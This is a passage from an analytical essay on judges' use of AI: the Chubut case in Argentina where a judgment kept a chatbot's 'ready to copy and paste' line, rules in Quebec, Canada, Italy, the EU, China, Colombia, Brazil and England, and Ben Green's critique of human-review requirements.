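A person who loses a case wants to know why. If the judge decided on one ground and the judgment gives another, that person does not learn why they lost, even if the result is right and the text is persuasive. On this view, a judge must state the grounds on which they actually decided, and pasting in a machine's reasons breaches that duty.

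In *The Judicial Duty to State Reasons in the Age of Automation*, Hendrickx (2024) describes the duty under the European Convention on Human Rights as formal. A judgment must give reasons that address the parties' essential arguments, whether or not those reasons are correct. Brazil and Mexico require fuller reasons, while common law countries have no general duty to give any. None of these rules, as Hendrickx describes them, requires the stated reasons to be the ones that moved the judge. In an Argentine case, a court tried to enforce that stronger duty.

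On 4 June 2025 a criminal judge in Esquel, a town in Chubut province, sentenced a man to two and a half years in prison for breaking into a flat and stealing 2,000 pesos and 400 dollars. The defence had challenged the two main pieces of evidence, a police officer's analysis of security camera footage and an expert's comparison of that footage with the defendant and his car. Section IV of the written judgment rejected both challenges. Just above that section was a line in Spanish from an AI assistant: "Here is point IV re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste".

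The appeal court annulled the conviction and the trial that October, although neither side had raised the use of AI. In the Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel's *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A* (2025), Judge Carina Estefanía wrote that nobody knew which assistant the trial judge had used or what he had asked it. The parties and the appeal court therefore could not trace his reasoning, and he had probably delegated the decision. He had also apparently broken the province's AI rules by giving the assistant people's names, and had not checked its text properly. Estefanía added that without the leftover line, the court would never have discovered his use of AI.

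The line supports a weaker conclusion. "Re-edited" suggests that an earlier version of the section existed, and the judge may have written it. He had also announced his verdict in court before issuing the written reasons. The text does not show whether he delegated the editing, the reasoning or the decision.

Chubut's top court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia, revoked the annulment on 13 March 2026 in *Provincia del Chubut c/ Payalef, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja*. It held that appeal courts review the reasons in a judgment, not the judge's private deliberation or the tools behind it. They may annul a judgment only if the fault harmed a party or substantially affected a constitutional guarantee. The AI rules still bind judges, but breaking them does not make a judgment invalid. The court sent the case to a new appeal panel, which must hear the defence's original objections.

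Both courts agreed that a judge may not delegate judging. The top court's approach leaves almost no way to enforce this rule if the judgment reads well, and Diario Río Negro's *Listo para copiar y pegar* raises the question of what happens if AI does shape the reasoning. Estefanía's approach is also flawed, because it penalises a judge who forgets to delete a line but spares one who remembers.

A court that reviews only the stated reasons can still catch many errors. A second appeal judge, Martín Zacchino, noticed that section IV described the footage as shown, although prosecutors never played it at the trial. A court can correct such an error without knowing whether a person or a machine introduced it. Perfil's *Cuando la IA dicta sentencia* reports that another Argentine appeal court, in Azul, annulled a family court decision in 2026 because it relied on false citations.

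Disciplinary proceedings have achieved little so far. The Esquel appeal court asked for an investigation of the judge. Jornada's *El Consejo de la Magistratura archivó la denuncia contra el juez Richeri* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the provincial council that handles complaints against judges shelved one that three lawyers had brought against him for poor performance. The council found no grounds for a removal trial or any other sanction. The complaint may have concerned matters other than the chatbot, so its outcome does not establish what a judge risks by delegating to AI.

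The top court's respect for private deliberation raises a more basic objection, that nobody can see inside a judge's head either. Hendrickx answers that people regulate themselves by the reasons they give. A judge who writes that a stain on a fifteen-year-old carpet is not damage will feel some pressure to say the same next month, whereas a language model may start the next case without any record of what it wrote. A court could narrow this difference by supplying the model with earlier rulings. Written reasons also put this pressure on a judge only if the judge has read them and agrees with them.

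### Are clerks any different?

American law clerks have long drafted opinions for judges to sign. This is a fair comparison to raise against objections to AI drafting, but it does not excuse every kind of delegation. Estefanía pointed out that Chubut's criminal procedure code already forbids judges to delegate judicial functions to junior staff and invalidates the results if they do. Under such a rule, a judge who signs reasoning unread is equally at fault whether a clerk or a chatbot wrote it.

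Practice also varies. Justices of the UK Supreme Court typically write their own judgments. One participant in the focus groups by Solovey and colleagues lets an assistant analyse cases or prepare a chronology, but goes back to the cases and documents before writing. Another said that writing involves thinking the result through. Participants were more open to AI drafts in the lower courts, where judges have many more cases and less time for each.

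In both situations, the important question is whether the judge has made the reasons their own. If so, the judge can say which argument was decisive, what would have changed the result, and why a particular sentence is in the draft, and it matters much less who typed the first version. A court could check this by having a colleague ask a judge those questions about a few recent judgments, some drafted with AI and some without. Nobody seems to have tried this, and Chubut's top court would probably regard it as intruding on secret deliberation.

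### Control by a supplier or a government

Judges are supposed to decide without pressure from governments, companies or anyone else. Hendrickx warns that a company could leave whole lines of case law out of its model's training data, on purpose or by accident, and that intellectual property rights could keep judges from noticing, but gives no example of a company doing this to influence a court.

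The argument from independence does not depend on the AI system making errors. A judge whose salary a minister could cut at will would not be independent, even if the minister never cut it. Likewise, a court using a model that its supplier could change at will would depend on the supplier's restraint.

The supplier of an AI model can change it at any time, in every court that uses it, without telling anyone. Other outsiders already influence courts. Parliaments write the statutes, governments often choose the judges, and someone decides which judgments to publish. According to Hendrickx, the Netherlands publishes only 4% of its judgments and Belgium 1%. But a statute is public, and a government that appoints a judge normally cannot give that judge orders afterwards.

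A small change would be very hard to notice. Suppose landlords win half of all deposit disputes, and an update to the model raises that to 52%. A judge who decides 400 such cases would see about eight extra wins for landlords, but chance often moves the total by about ten. Across 250 judges, the same update changes 2,000 results out of 100,000, far more than chance would explain. Only someone who pooled the figures from all 250 judges would notice, and they would still have to rule out a change in the law or in the kinds of cases that reach court.

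Human courts spread this risk among many people. Five judges usually hear a case in the UK Supreme Court, so anyone who wanted to fix the result would have to influence at least three of them.

Courts could build their own systems, but Hendrickx doubts that they can afford to. If a government ministry built the system, control would pass to an institution that prosecutes people and is often a party in court. A cheaper option is to run a model with downloadable weights on the court's own computers. Nobody outside the court could then change the model without the court noticing, although it would still reflect the developer's original choices. The court would have to test such a model carefully, because the ones Suttle and Lillis tested often changed their answers when given one side's argument.

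Chubut's top court defended secrecy by appealing to judicial independence, reasoning that judges who had to account for the materials behind a decision would lose some of their freedom to decide. Secrecy protects judges from interference by their superiors, but it also makes it harder for the parties to learn which company's model a judge used. Without that information, they cannot look for a pattern in the results.

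### What people will accept

A court settles a dispute only if the losing side mostly goes along with the result. Hendrickx draws on the psychologist Tom Tyler, who links people's willingness to obey an authority to whether they think it treated them fairly. If people do not feel that a machine has heard them, even its correct rulings may not end their disputes.

The UK judges made much the same point from experience. Solovey and colleagues spoke to five Supreme Court justices, one Court of Appeal judge, five High Court judges and one county court judge, in three one-hour sessions. One judge described a trial as cathartic, because the loser can say they had a fair hearing, understand why they lost and move on. Another imagined society deciding that only a person should take children away from a family: "It doesn't matter whether the AI would do it better". The judges also recognised that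 attitudes could change after 15 years of AI making decisions in other parts of life.

They did not want a human judge for everything. One contrasted a "cheap and cheerful" AI tool for a £500 dispute over a used car with a decision to send someone to prison. In a survey that Solovey and colleagues cite, Portuguese judges were also wary of robot judges but keen on AI clerks.

These are judges' beliefs about the people who appear before them, and nobody in the focus groups spoke as a litigant. Only one of the twelve judges sat in a county court, where people bring most smaller claims. Judges also have a stake in the answer. One worried that if AI made the job less enjoyable, good lawyers would stop taking the pay cut that usually comes with becoming a High Court judge.

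Research on public attitudes gives some support to their view. Hendrickx cites a study by Yalcin and colleagues in which people trusted algorithms less than human judges in complex cases. Hendrickx also cites Martin and Waldman (2023), who studied decisions by companies and found that only a right of appeal to a human tended to make an algorithm's decision seem legitimate. People may expect more from a court than from a company, so this finding may not apply fully to courts.

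But acceptance is a weak basis for an argument about justice. People have accepted many unfair procedures, and a court could win acceptance by hiding its use of AI. A Fifth Circuit opinion quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy warns against a public perception of outsourcing by federal judges, but secrecy would prevent that perception too.

Hendrickx's definition of legitimacy avoids this problem because it requires both that people believe in a court's authority and that the court deserve it. On that definition, acceptance counts only if people know how the court reached its decision, so the argument requires courts to be open about their use of AI. It is also the only one of the four arguments that a change in public opinion could defeat, because it would favour machines if informed litigants came to prefer them.

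### A quick decision with a right to a human judge

Delay is the best reason to limit all four arguments. One of the UK judges said that people bring about 1.5 million small money claims a year and that the vast majority never reach a judge. Many of these presumably end in payment, settlement or default. But another participant noted that a small claim is not worth pursuing if it requires a lawyer, and some people would realistically get no decision at all if a machine didn't make it.

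In the Argentine province of Río Negro, the administrative courts produced 3,461 of their 4,373 rulings (79%) with AI assistance in the first half of 2026, according to BarilocheOpina's *Río Negro* (2026). Judges still make the final decision. The figure measures how often the courts use AI, but not how much sooner they issue rulings.

Where the law allows it, a court could offer a quick machine decision with a right to a new hearing before a judge. A tenant who needs a deposit back to rent the next flat may reasonably prefer an answer in two weeks to a human hearing in ten months. If a party asked for a judge in one claim out of five, 1,000 claims would lead to only 200 hearings, and those would take place sooner. If every losing party asked, the court would decide each case twice and save no hearings. A fee for the new hearing would discourage hopeless requests, but also well-founded ones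 from people with little money.

The judge would have to hear the case from the beginning. If the judge deferred to the machine's findings of fact, as appeal courts often defer to a trial judge's, no person would have decided whom to believe. The UK judges regarded finding the facts as a central part of work in the lower courts and would not give it to AI. With a new hearing, a judge would give their own reasons and answer for the result, at least for everyone who asked for one. A new hearing would do less to protect independence, because the supplier's model would still decide the 800 cases in which nobody asked for one.

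It also matters who can choose to have a machine decide the case. If both sides must agree, a landlord holding the deposit gains from delay and can refuse. If the claimant alone can choose, a debt buyer could send thousands of claims through the machine. Few defendants in Los Angeles debt cases respond, and people who ignore a lawsuit are unlikely to ask for a new hearing. A court could let individuals choose a machine decision against a company but not the reverse, and have a person review every case in which the defendant never replied.

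## What the law reserves for human judges

A right to a new hearing brings in a judge after a machine has decided, while most existing rules set out beforehand what a machine may do in a case. Quebec's courts list the tasks that judges should not give to AI. China's top court lets AI help with nearly any task, as long as a judge makes the decision. Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ) also allows AI in most tasks, but requires a judge to review the output and the court's computer system to record the use. These approaches lead to different rules even for ordinary work such as drafting reasons.

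### Lists of tasks

In March 2026 La Presse, a Montreal newspaper, reported that a Quebec Superior Court judgment referred to case law that did not exist. The judgment, in a commercial fraud case, was for more than $120 million, according to National's *Where’s the source for this?* The defendants have appealed, alleging that it includes fake Supreme Court of Canada cases. Nobody has confirmed that the judge used AI, but according to Global News' *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning*, the episode gave the province's judges a sense of urgency in their work on AI rules.

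Quebec's four chief justices signed joint guidelines on 31 August 2026. They said in a press release from the Cour supérieure du Québec (2026) that they wanted to reassure the public. The guidelines, the Cour supérieure du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*, advise judges against using generative AI for legal reasoning, analysing facts, weighing evidence or credibility, choosing the outcome, or writing any part of the analysis. Judges may consider using it to correct or translate texts they have already written, build a chronology from facts they have already identified, produce a purely descriptive summary, or search a specific document. They have to check every result against the source.

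The term "purely descriptive" is hard to apply. The guidelines distinguish reporting who said what, and in what order, from choosing what is relevant, decisive or credible, which only a judge may do. In the age discrimination case, a request for every sentence in the transcripts that mentions the plaintiff's age would be descriptive, but Judge Rodriguez's request for statements that appear discriminatory would not, because the tool has to select which remarks matter. Summaries are harder to classify, because selecting what to keep requires some judgment of relevance. On a strict reading, the guidelines rule out most of the summaries a busy judge would want.

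They also advise against asking AI for outside information that could influence a decision unless the parties have had a chance to debate it. Under this advice, Judge Newsom would have had to show both sides ChatGPT's answers about "landscaping" before relying on them.

Some of Quebec's limits reflect the software available there more than any view of what judging is. Judges may not have AI correct or translate draft judgments, and should not give a draft to an AI tool at all, because drafts are confidential and no Quebec court had an approved, secure tool when the chief justices signed. New Law Journal's *Chancellor sets out AI use on the Bench* (2026) reports that judges in England write their judgments as usual, then use AI to suggest changes for an anonymised version. Quebec may be able to relax its rule later. Its Superior Court tested AI agents with 22 volunteer judges, about 11% of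 its bench, between December 2025 and March 2026 (*Evaluation Report Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project*, Superior Court of Québec, 2026).

The joint guidelines cover only judges, although much AI text reaches judges through staff. A separate governance framework from the Superior Court of Québec partly fills this gap by also requiring the lawyers who support judges to verify what they generate with AI.

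Dmitry Shniger, a lawyer, complained that the joint guidelines catalogue prohibitions without telling judges how to use the technology properly, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Quebec's judicial AI guidelines tell judges only what not to do* (2026). Six weeks after Quebec published them, the Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees federally appointed judges, issued guidelines with more to offer on that score. Vernier (2026), in *IA : le Conseil canadien de la magistrature trace la ligne rouge*, sets out the council's three categories:

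- **Permitted:** help with administration and drafting, chronologies of uncontested facts, summaries that the judge then checks, and improving the form of the judge's own text.
- **Limited, with independent verification:** spotting inconsistencies in the evidence, identifying ranges of sentences or damages, and translating preliminary reasons.
- **Prohibited:** settling questions of law or fact, assessing credibility, exercising discretion, deciding guilt or sentence, and putting court documents into tools outside the court's control.

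Judges of Quebec's Superior Court and Court of Appeal are subject to both sets of guidelines, which differ slightly. The council allows a judge to ask a court-approved tool for a list of the inconsistencies in a witness's testimony and then check each one against the transcript. But under Quebec's optional self-assessment form for judges, a request to assess credibility or consistency is a reason not to use AI.

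Italy's list is in a statute, Article 15 of Law 132 of 2025, which reserves to the judge every decision on interpreting and applying the law, on assessing facts and evidence, and on issuing rulings. The list is similar to Quebec's, but it reserves only the decision at each step, not the work that leads up to it. An Italian judge could apparently read an AI system's proposed interpretation of a lease and then adopt or reject it, whereas a Quebec judge should not ask for one.

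The same article gives Italy's justice ministry the power to authorise AI in the ordinary courts until the European Union's AI Act fully applies. This lets a government department control which AI tools judges can use, which raises a concern about judicial independence. Delays to the EU's timetable prolong the arrangement.

### The final decision

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies as high-risk any AI system meant to help a court research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a set of facts. It does not forbid judges to use such systems, but their makers must manage risks, document how the system works, keep logs and make human oversight possible. Purely administrative tools are not classified as high-risk, nor are some tools that only do preparatory work or improve something a person has already finished, unless they profile people.

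The Act's best-known sentence about judges, in recital 61, states that final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity. Recitals explain the purpose of EU legislation and help courts interpret it, but they create no duties by themselves. None of the Act's binding articles repeats the sentence, so the rule that a person must decide the case depends mostly on national law and the right to a fair trial.

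The high-risk duties are also not in force yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026, and those for judicial AI now start on 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

In its December 2022 opinions on AI in the judicial field, China's Supreme People's Court adopted the rule that judges make the final decision and AI may not replace them in deciding cases, however far the technology advances. AI results are for reference only, the judge bears the responsibility, and users may stop using the tool at any time. Within those limits, the court encourages wide use of AI, including for recommending similar cases, assisting with sentencing and generating documents. The Shenzhen system complies with the rule because a judge decides first and a language model then writes the reasons.

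The opinions also promote software that warns court managers when a judgment departs from the usual pattern. These warnings can catch corrupt or careless decisions. But a judge who knows that an unusual sentence will trigger a warning has a reason to follow the recommendation, even with a formal right to ignore it, and this weakens the claim that the AI is only for reference.

Colombia's Constitutional Court set limits on judges' use of AI in judgment T-323 of 2024, which reviewed a case about an autistic boy whose family wanted his health insurer to waive charges for his treatment. In January 2023 Juan Manuel Padilla, a judge in Cartagena, had ruled for the boy and included ChatGPT's answers to several legal questions in his reasons. The Constitutional Court found no breach of due process, because Padilla had consulted ChatGPT after reaching and justifying his decision, so the tool had not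 replaced him. It told judges who use AI to be open about it, verify the answers and not let it substitute for human reasoning. It also ordered the body that runs the judiciary to write guidelines, which followed in December 2024.

The result depended on the order of events, which outsiders can rarely establish. Padilla's use of ChatGPT was visible because he disclosed it in the judgment. If another judge asked ChatGPT the same questions before deciding, was persuaded by the answers and left them out of the judgment, nobody would have a reason to ask about timing. Quebec's self-assessment form addresses this by asking whether the judge formed their own analysis before consulting the tool and kept a record of it.

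Draft guidelines from the Council of Europe require that humans make the final decision, guarantee effective access to a human judge, and provide that the output of generative AI is never binding. If an AI system issued quick rulings and people could request a new hearing before a human judge, the guarantee of access would be met. But if the rulings bound people who did not request a hearing, they would conflict with the rule that AI output is never binding.

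### How much review is enough

A judge can make the final decision in a few seconds by accepting an AI system's output. Rules on human review are meant to prevent this. Article 14 of the AI Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires whoever uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

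Awareness is probably the weakest of these safeguards. Engel and Grgić-Hlača found that written warnings about a risk tool did not change people's bail decisions. Article 14 also does not require proof that overseers catch errors, and it sets no minimum time for a review.

In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the EU Court of Justice considered when a person has too little involvement in a decision for it to count as a human one. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells banks scores estimating how likely borrowers are to repay. EU data protection law generally prohibits decisions with serious effects on a person that rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred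 the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was poor.

The SCHUFA ruling was about lending, and a separate EU directive covers data in criminal cases, so the ruling does not directly govern risk scores at sentencing. If judges applied its reasoning there, they would need to know how much a score changes decisions. The Dane County trial showed that a high rate of agreement between scores and decisions does not measure this, and few courts have a similar trial to draw on.

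Brazil has the most detailed rules on human review. The CNJ's Resolution 615 of March 2025 lets judges use language models as support if they guide, check and revise the output and remain fully responsible for the decision. Drafting supporting text for a judgment counts as low-risk if the judge gives the instructions and supervises the final version. Tools that weigh evidence or reach conclusions about how the law applies to the facts are high-risk and need closer auditing. The judge may choose whether to mention AI in the decision, but the court's system must automatically log any use of generative AI in drafting.

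Brazilian courts may not support a decision with AI that evaluates people's personality or behaviour to predict crime or reoffending, even with human review. The EU AI Act's ban on crime prediction is narrower. It covers predictions based solely on profiling or personality traits, and does not apply to tools that support a human assessment of facts linked to a crime.

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary of England and Wales published its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) in October 2026. According to Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026), the responsible judge must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work, and AI must not determine the outcome or displace judicial reasoning, analysis or discretion. The judiciary's more practical guidance, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*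 (2025), makes judges personally responsible for everything produced in their name and also applies to clerks and judicial assistants. It lists summarising as a potentially useful task for AI and advises against relying on chatbots for legal research or analysis.

Sir Colin Birss, who leads the English judiciary's work on AI, used ChatGPT for part of a judgment in 2023. He said he already knew the answer and could tell whether ChatGPT's was acceptable. A judge who asks AI to summarise evidence they have not read cannot meet that demanding standard for checking its output.

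UNESCO's guidelines for courts and tribunals, published in December 2025, offer 15 principles to judiciaries without rules of their own. The Victorian Law Reform Commission, which advises an Australian state government, also proposes principles, including human oversight. Such principles can be adopted easily in different legal systems, but a clerk cannot determine from "human oversight" alone whether to upload transcripts to an AI system.

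### Three tasks under eight sets of rules

Suppose a judge wants AI to produce a chronology from the parties' filings, write the reasons for a decision the judge has already made, and suggest a sentence. The table applies the most natural reading of each set of rules to these tasks. Few of the rules mention all three, so several entries are open to argument.

| Rules | Chronology of the filings | Reasons after the judge has decided | Suggested sentence |
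|---|---|---|---|
| Quebec | Only from facts the judge has already identified | No, not even in part | No |
| Canadian Judicial Council | Yes, for uncontested facts | Help with wording, but not with settling law or fact | A range, with independent checking |
| Italy | Yes | Probably, if the conclusions are the judge's own | Not expressly barred, but the judge must decide |
| EU AI Act | Yes, probably outside the high-risk category | Yes, usually as a high-risk use | Yes, as a high-risk use |
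| China | Yes | Yes | Yes, for reference |
| Colombia | Yes, with checking | Accepted in the 2024 ruling | Doubtful |
| Brazil | Yes, with review | Yes, on the judge's instructions and with review | High-risk, and barred if it relies on predicted reoffending |
| England and Wales | Yes, with review | Unclear | Doubtful |

All eight accept some kind of chronology, but they differ on how much reading the tool may do. Rodriguez's timelines save his clerks time because the tool reads the filings itself. A Quebec judge has to pick out the events first, so the tool mainly saves sorting and typing. The Canadian Judicial Council's condition is easier to meet, but someone still has to know which facts the parties dispute. If the tenant says she reported the stain in March and the landlord says June, a chronology that lists only March favours the tenant's account.

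The regimes differ most on whether AI may write the reasons for a judge's decision. Chinese and Brazilian judges may have AI write them, while in Quebec this is close to the core of what AI is forbidden to do. Quebec's rule preserves the chance that a judge will discover, while writing, that the conclusion does not hold up. The rule is a greater burden in a system with caseloads like Brazil's. In England, a draft that a judge has reviewed line by line could meet the verification rule and still "displace" the judge's reasoning if the tool supplied the decisive argument.

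The form of an AI system's sentencing suggestion matters. A range drawn from past cases, such as two to four years for a particular kind of burglary, shows what other courts have done, and the judge can check it against those cases. If the system gives a single figure, such as three years and two months, the judge can only accept it or depart from it, and risks anchoring on it. Other systems score the chance of reoffending. Wisconsin judges may consider such a score within the limits set in *Loomis*, but Brazilian judges may not use one to justify a sentence.

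### What happens when a judge breaks the rules

Quebec's guidelines are worded as recommendations and set no penalty for a breach. The US federal judiciary's interim guidance is also advisory. That leaves the ordinary remedies of appeals and complaints about a judge's conduct, which work only if somebody notices the problem.

A court can annul an arbitral award that relies on invented authorities if someone notices them, as happened in Quebec. In August 2025 an arbitrator dismissed a claim against Santé Québec, the province's health agency. According to Gowling WLG, the award cited three court cases, an academic article and an arbitral award that did not exist, along with a real decision that did not support the point. The Superior Court annulled the award in April 2026. According to Arbitration Matters' *Québec*, the issue was the arbitrator's reliance on invented authorities, which undermined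 the integrity of the process, rather than whether using AI is itself a ground for annulment. BLG's *The Superior Court of Québec sets aside an arbitral award* (2026) interprets the judgment as setting guidelines for judicial decisions too.

The court also wrote that trust in the justice system could suffer if people believe an opaque machine decided a case (translated by Barry Sookman, 2026). But the award was annulled because its sources were false. An arbitrator who delegated all the reasoning to a tool that cited only real cases would have been much harder to catch. The approach of Chubut's top court in Argentina has the same gap.

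Enforcement elsewhere varies with what the rule regulates:

- Italy's Article 15 has no penalty of its own, so a party has to rely on an appeal or on ordinary judicial discipline.
- The AI Act will allow fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of the high-risk duties. Each country decides how far public authorities can face fines, and regulators may not interfere with courts acting in their judicial capacity. The threat therefore falls mostly on suppliers.
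- EU data protection authorities likewise have no power to supervise courts when they act judicially, so the SCHUFA ruling would reach a judge mainly through a party's appeal.
- China relies on supervision within the court hierarchy, including the same kind of software that flags unusual judgments.
- Colombia's Constitutional Court can set aside a decision that breaches due process, but in T-323 it found no breach.
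- In Brazil the CNJ can audit the logs and has disciplinary power over judges.
- England has one steering group that oversees the development, piloting and deployment of AI tools, according to Legal Cheek. Control over which tools judges have is easier to enforce than a rule about how carefully they read the output.

Brazil's log is the only one of these measures that works without a visible mistake or an admission. It would show an auditor if a judge had generated forty drafts in an afternoon and changed almost nothing. It would not record the judge's use of a chatbot on a personal phone. Because judges do not have to disclose AI use in the judgment, the parties may never learn that a log entry exists.

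In Canada too, judges may choose whether to disclose their use of AI. *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines* (Mach, 2026) reports that the Council compares this use to relying on law clerks or spelling checkers, which judges do not normally announce. Courts as institutions, however, should be ready to explain which tools they use and how they evaluated them. A litigant can then find out that the court has approved a summarising tool, but not whether the judge used it on their evidence.

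### Green's criticism of human review

Ben Green studied 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he argues that these policies fail because people are mostly unable to do the overseeing. They often cannot tell good advice from bad, and they both defer to bad advice and reject good advice.

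Green also argues, more troublingly for courts, that a review requirement can make things worse by legitimising a tool that an agency should not have bought. The agency can answer every complaint about accuracy or bias by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. If something goes wrong, that person takes the blame instead of the supplier and the officials who chose the tool. *Loomis*, in which the court accepted a secret formula and required written warnings, fits this pattern fairly well.

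Judges often override risk scores, which suggests they are not the passive reviewers Green fears. But frequent overrides don't show that judges supervise the algorithm well. Most of the judges Angelova and colleagues studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

People's ability to review AI output depends on the task. Law students with the Default Assistant caught most of its wrong recommendations, because each came with a page they could open. A judge has no comparable way to check a prediction about a defendant's behaviour next year. Green's criticism therefore applies strongly to a suggested sentence that relies on a risk score, but much less to a list of payment dates. A legal system could accept human review as a safeguard only for outputs that a person can check in the time available.

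Defenders of review can also point out that courts without AI make many errors. AI played no part, for instance, in the seriously defective default judgments in the Los Angeles audit. Rejecting a tool because judges supervise it imperfectly makes sense only if courts would do better without it.

Green would keep people in the process but shift the burden of proof to the agency, which would have to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision and that the planned form of review works in practice. The public would have a say before the agency adopted the algorithm. Giving the public a say is difficult for courts, because a legislature that approves judges' tools one by one gains influence over how judges decide. A judicial council could approve the tools instead and publish its evidence for outsiders to criticise.

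The evidence Green asks for is not hard to collect. Before adopting a summarising tool, a court could deliberately leave material out of summaries of closed cases and count how many of the omissions its judges find in the time they have on a normal day. If they find only a few, requiring a judge to review every summary gives the parties very little protection.
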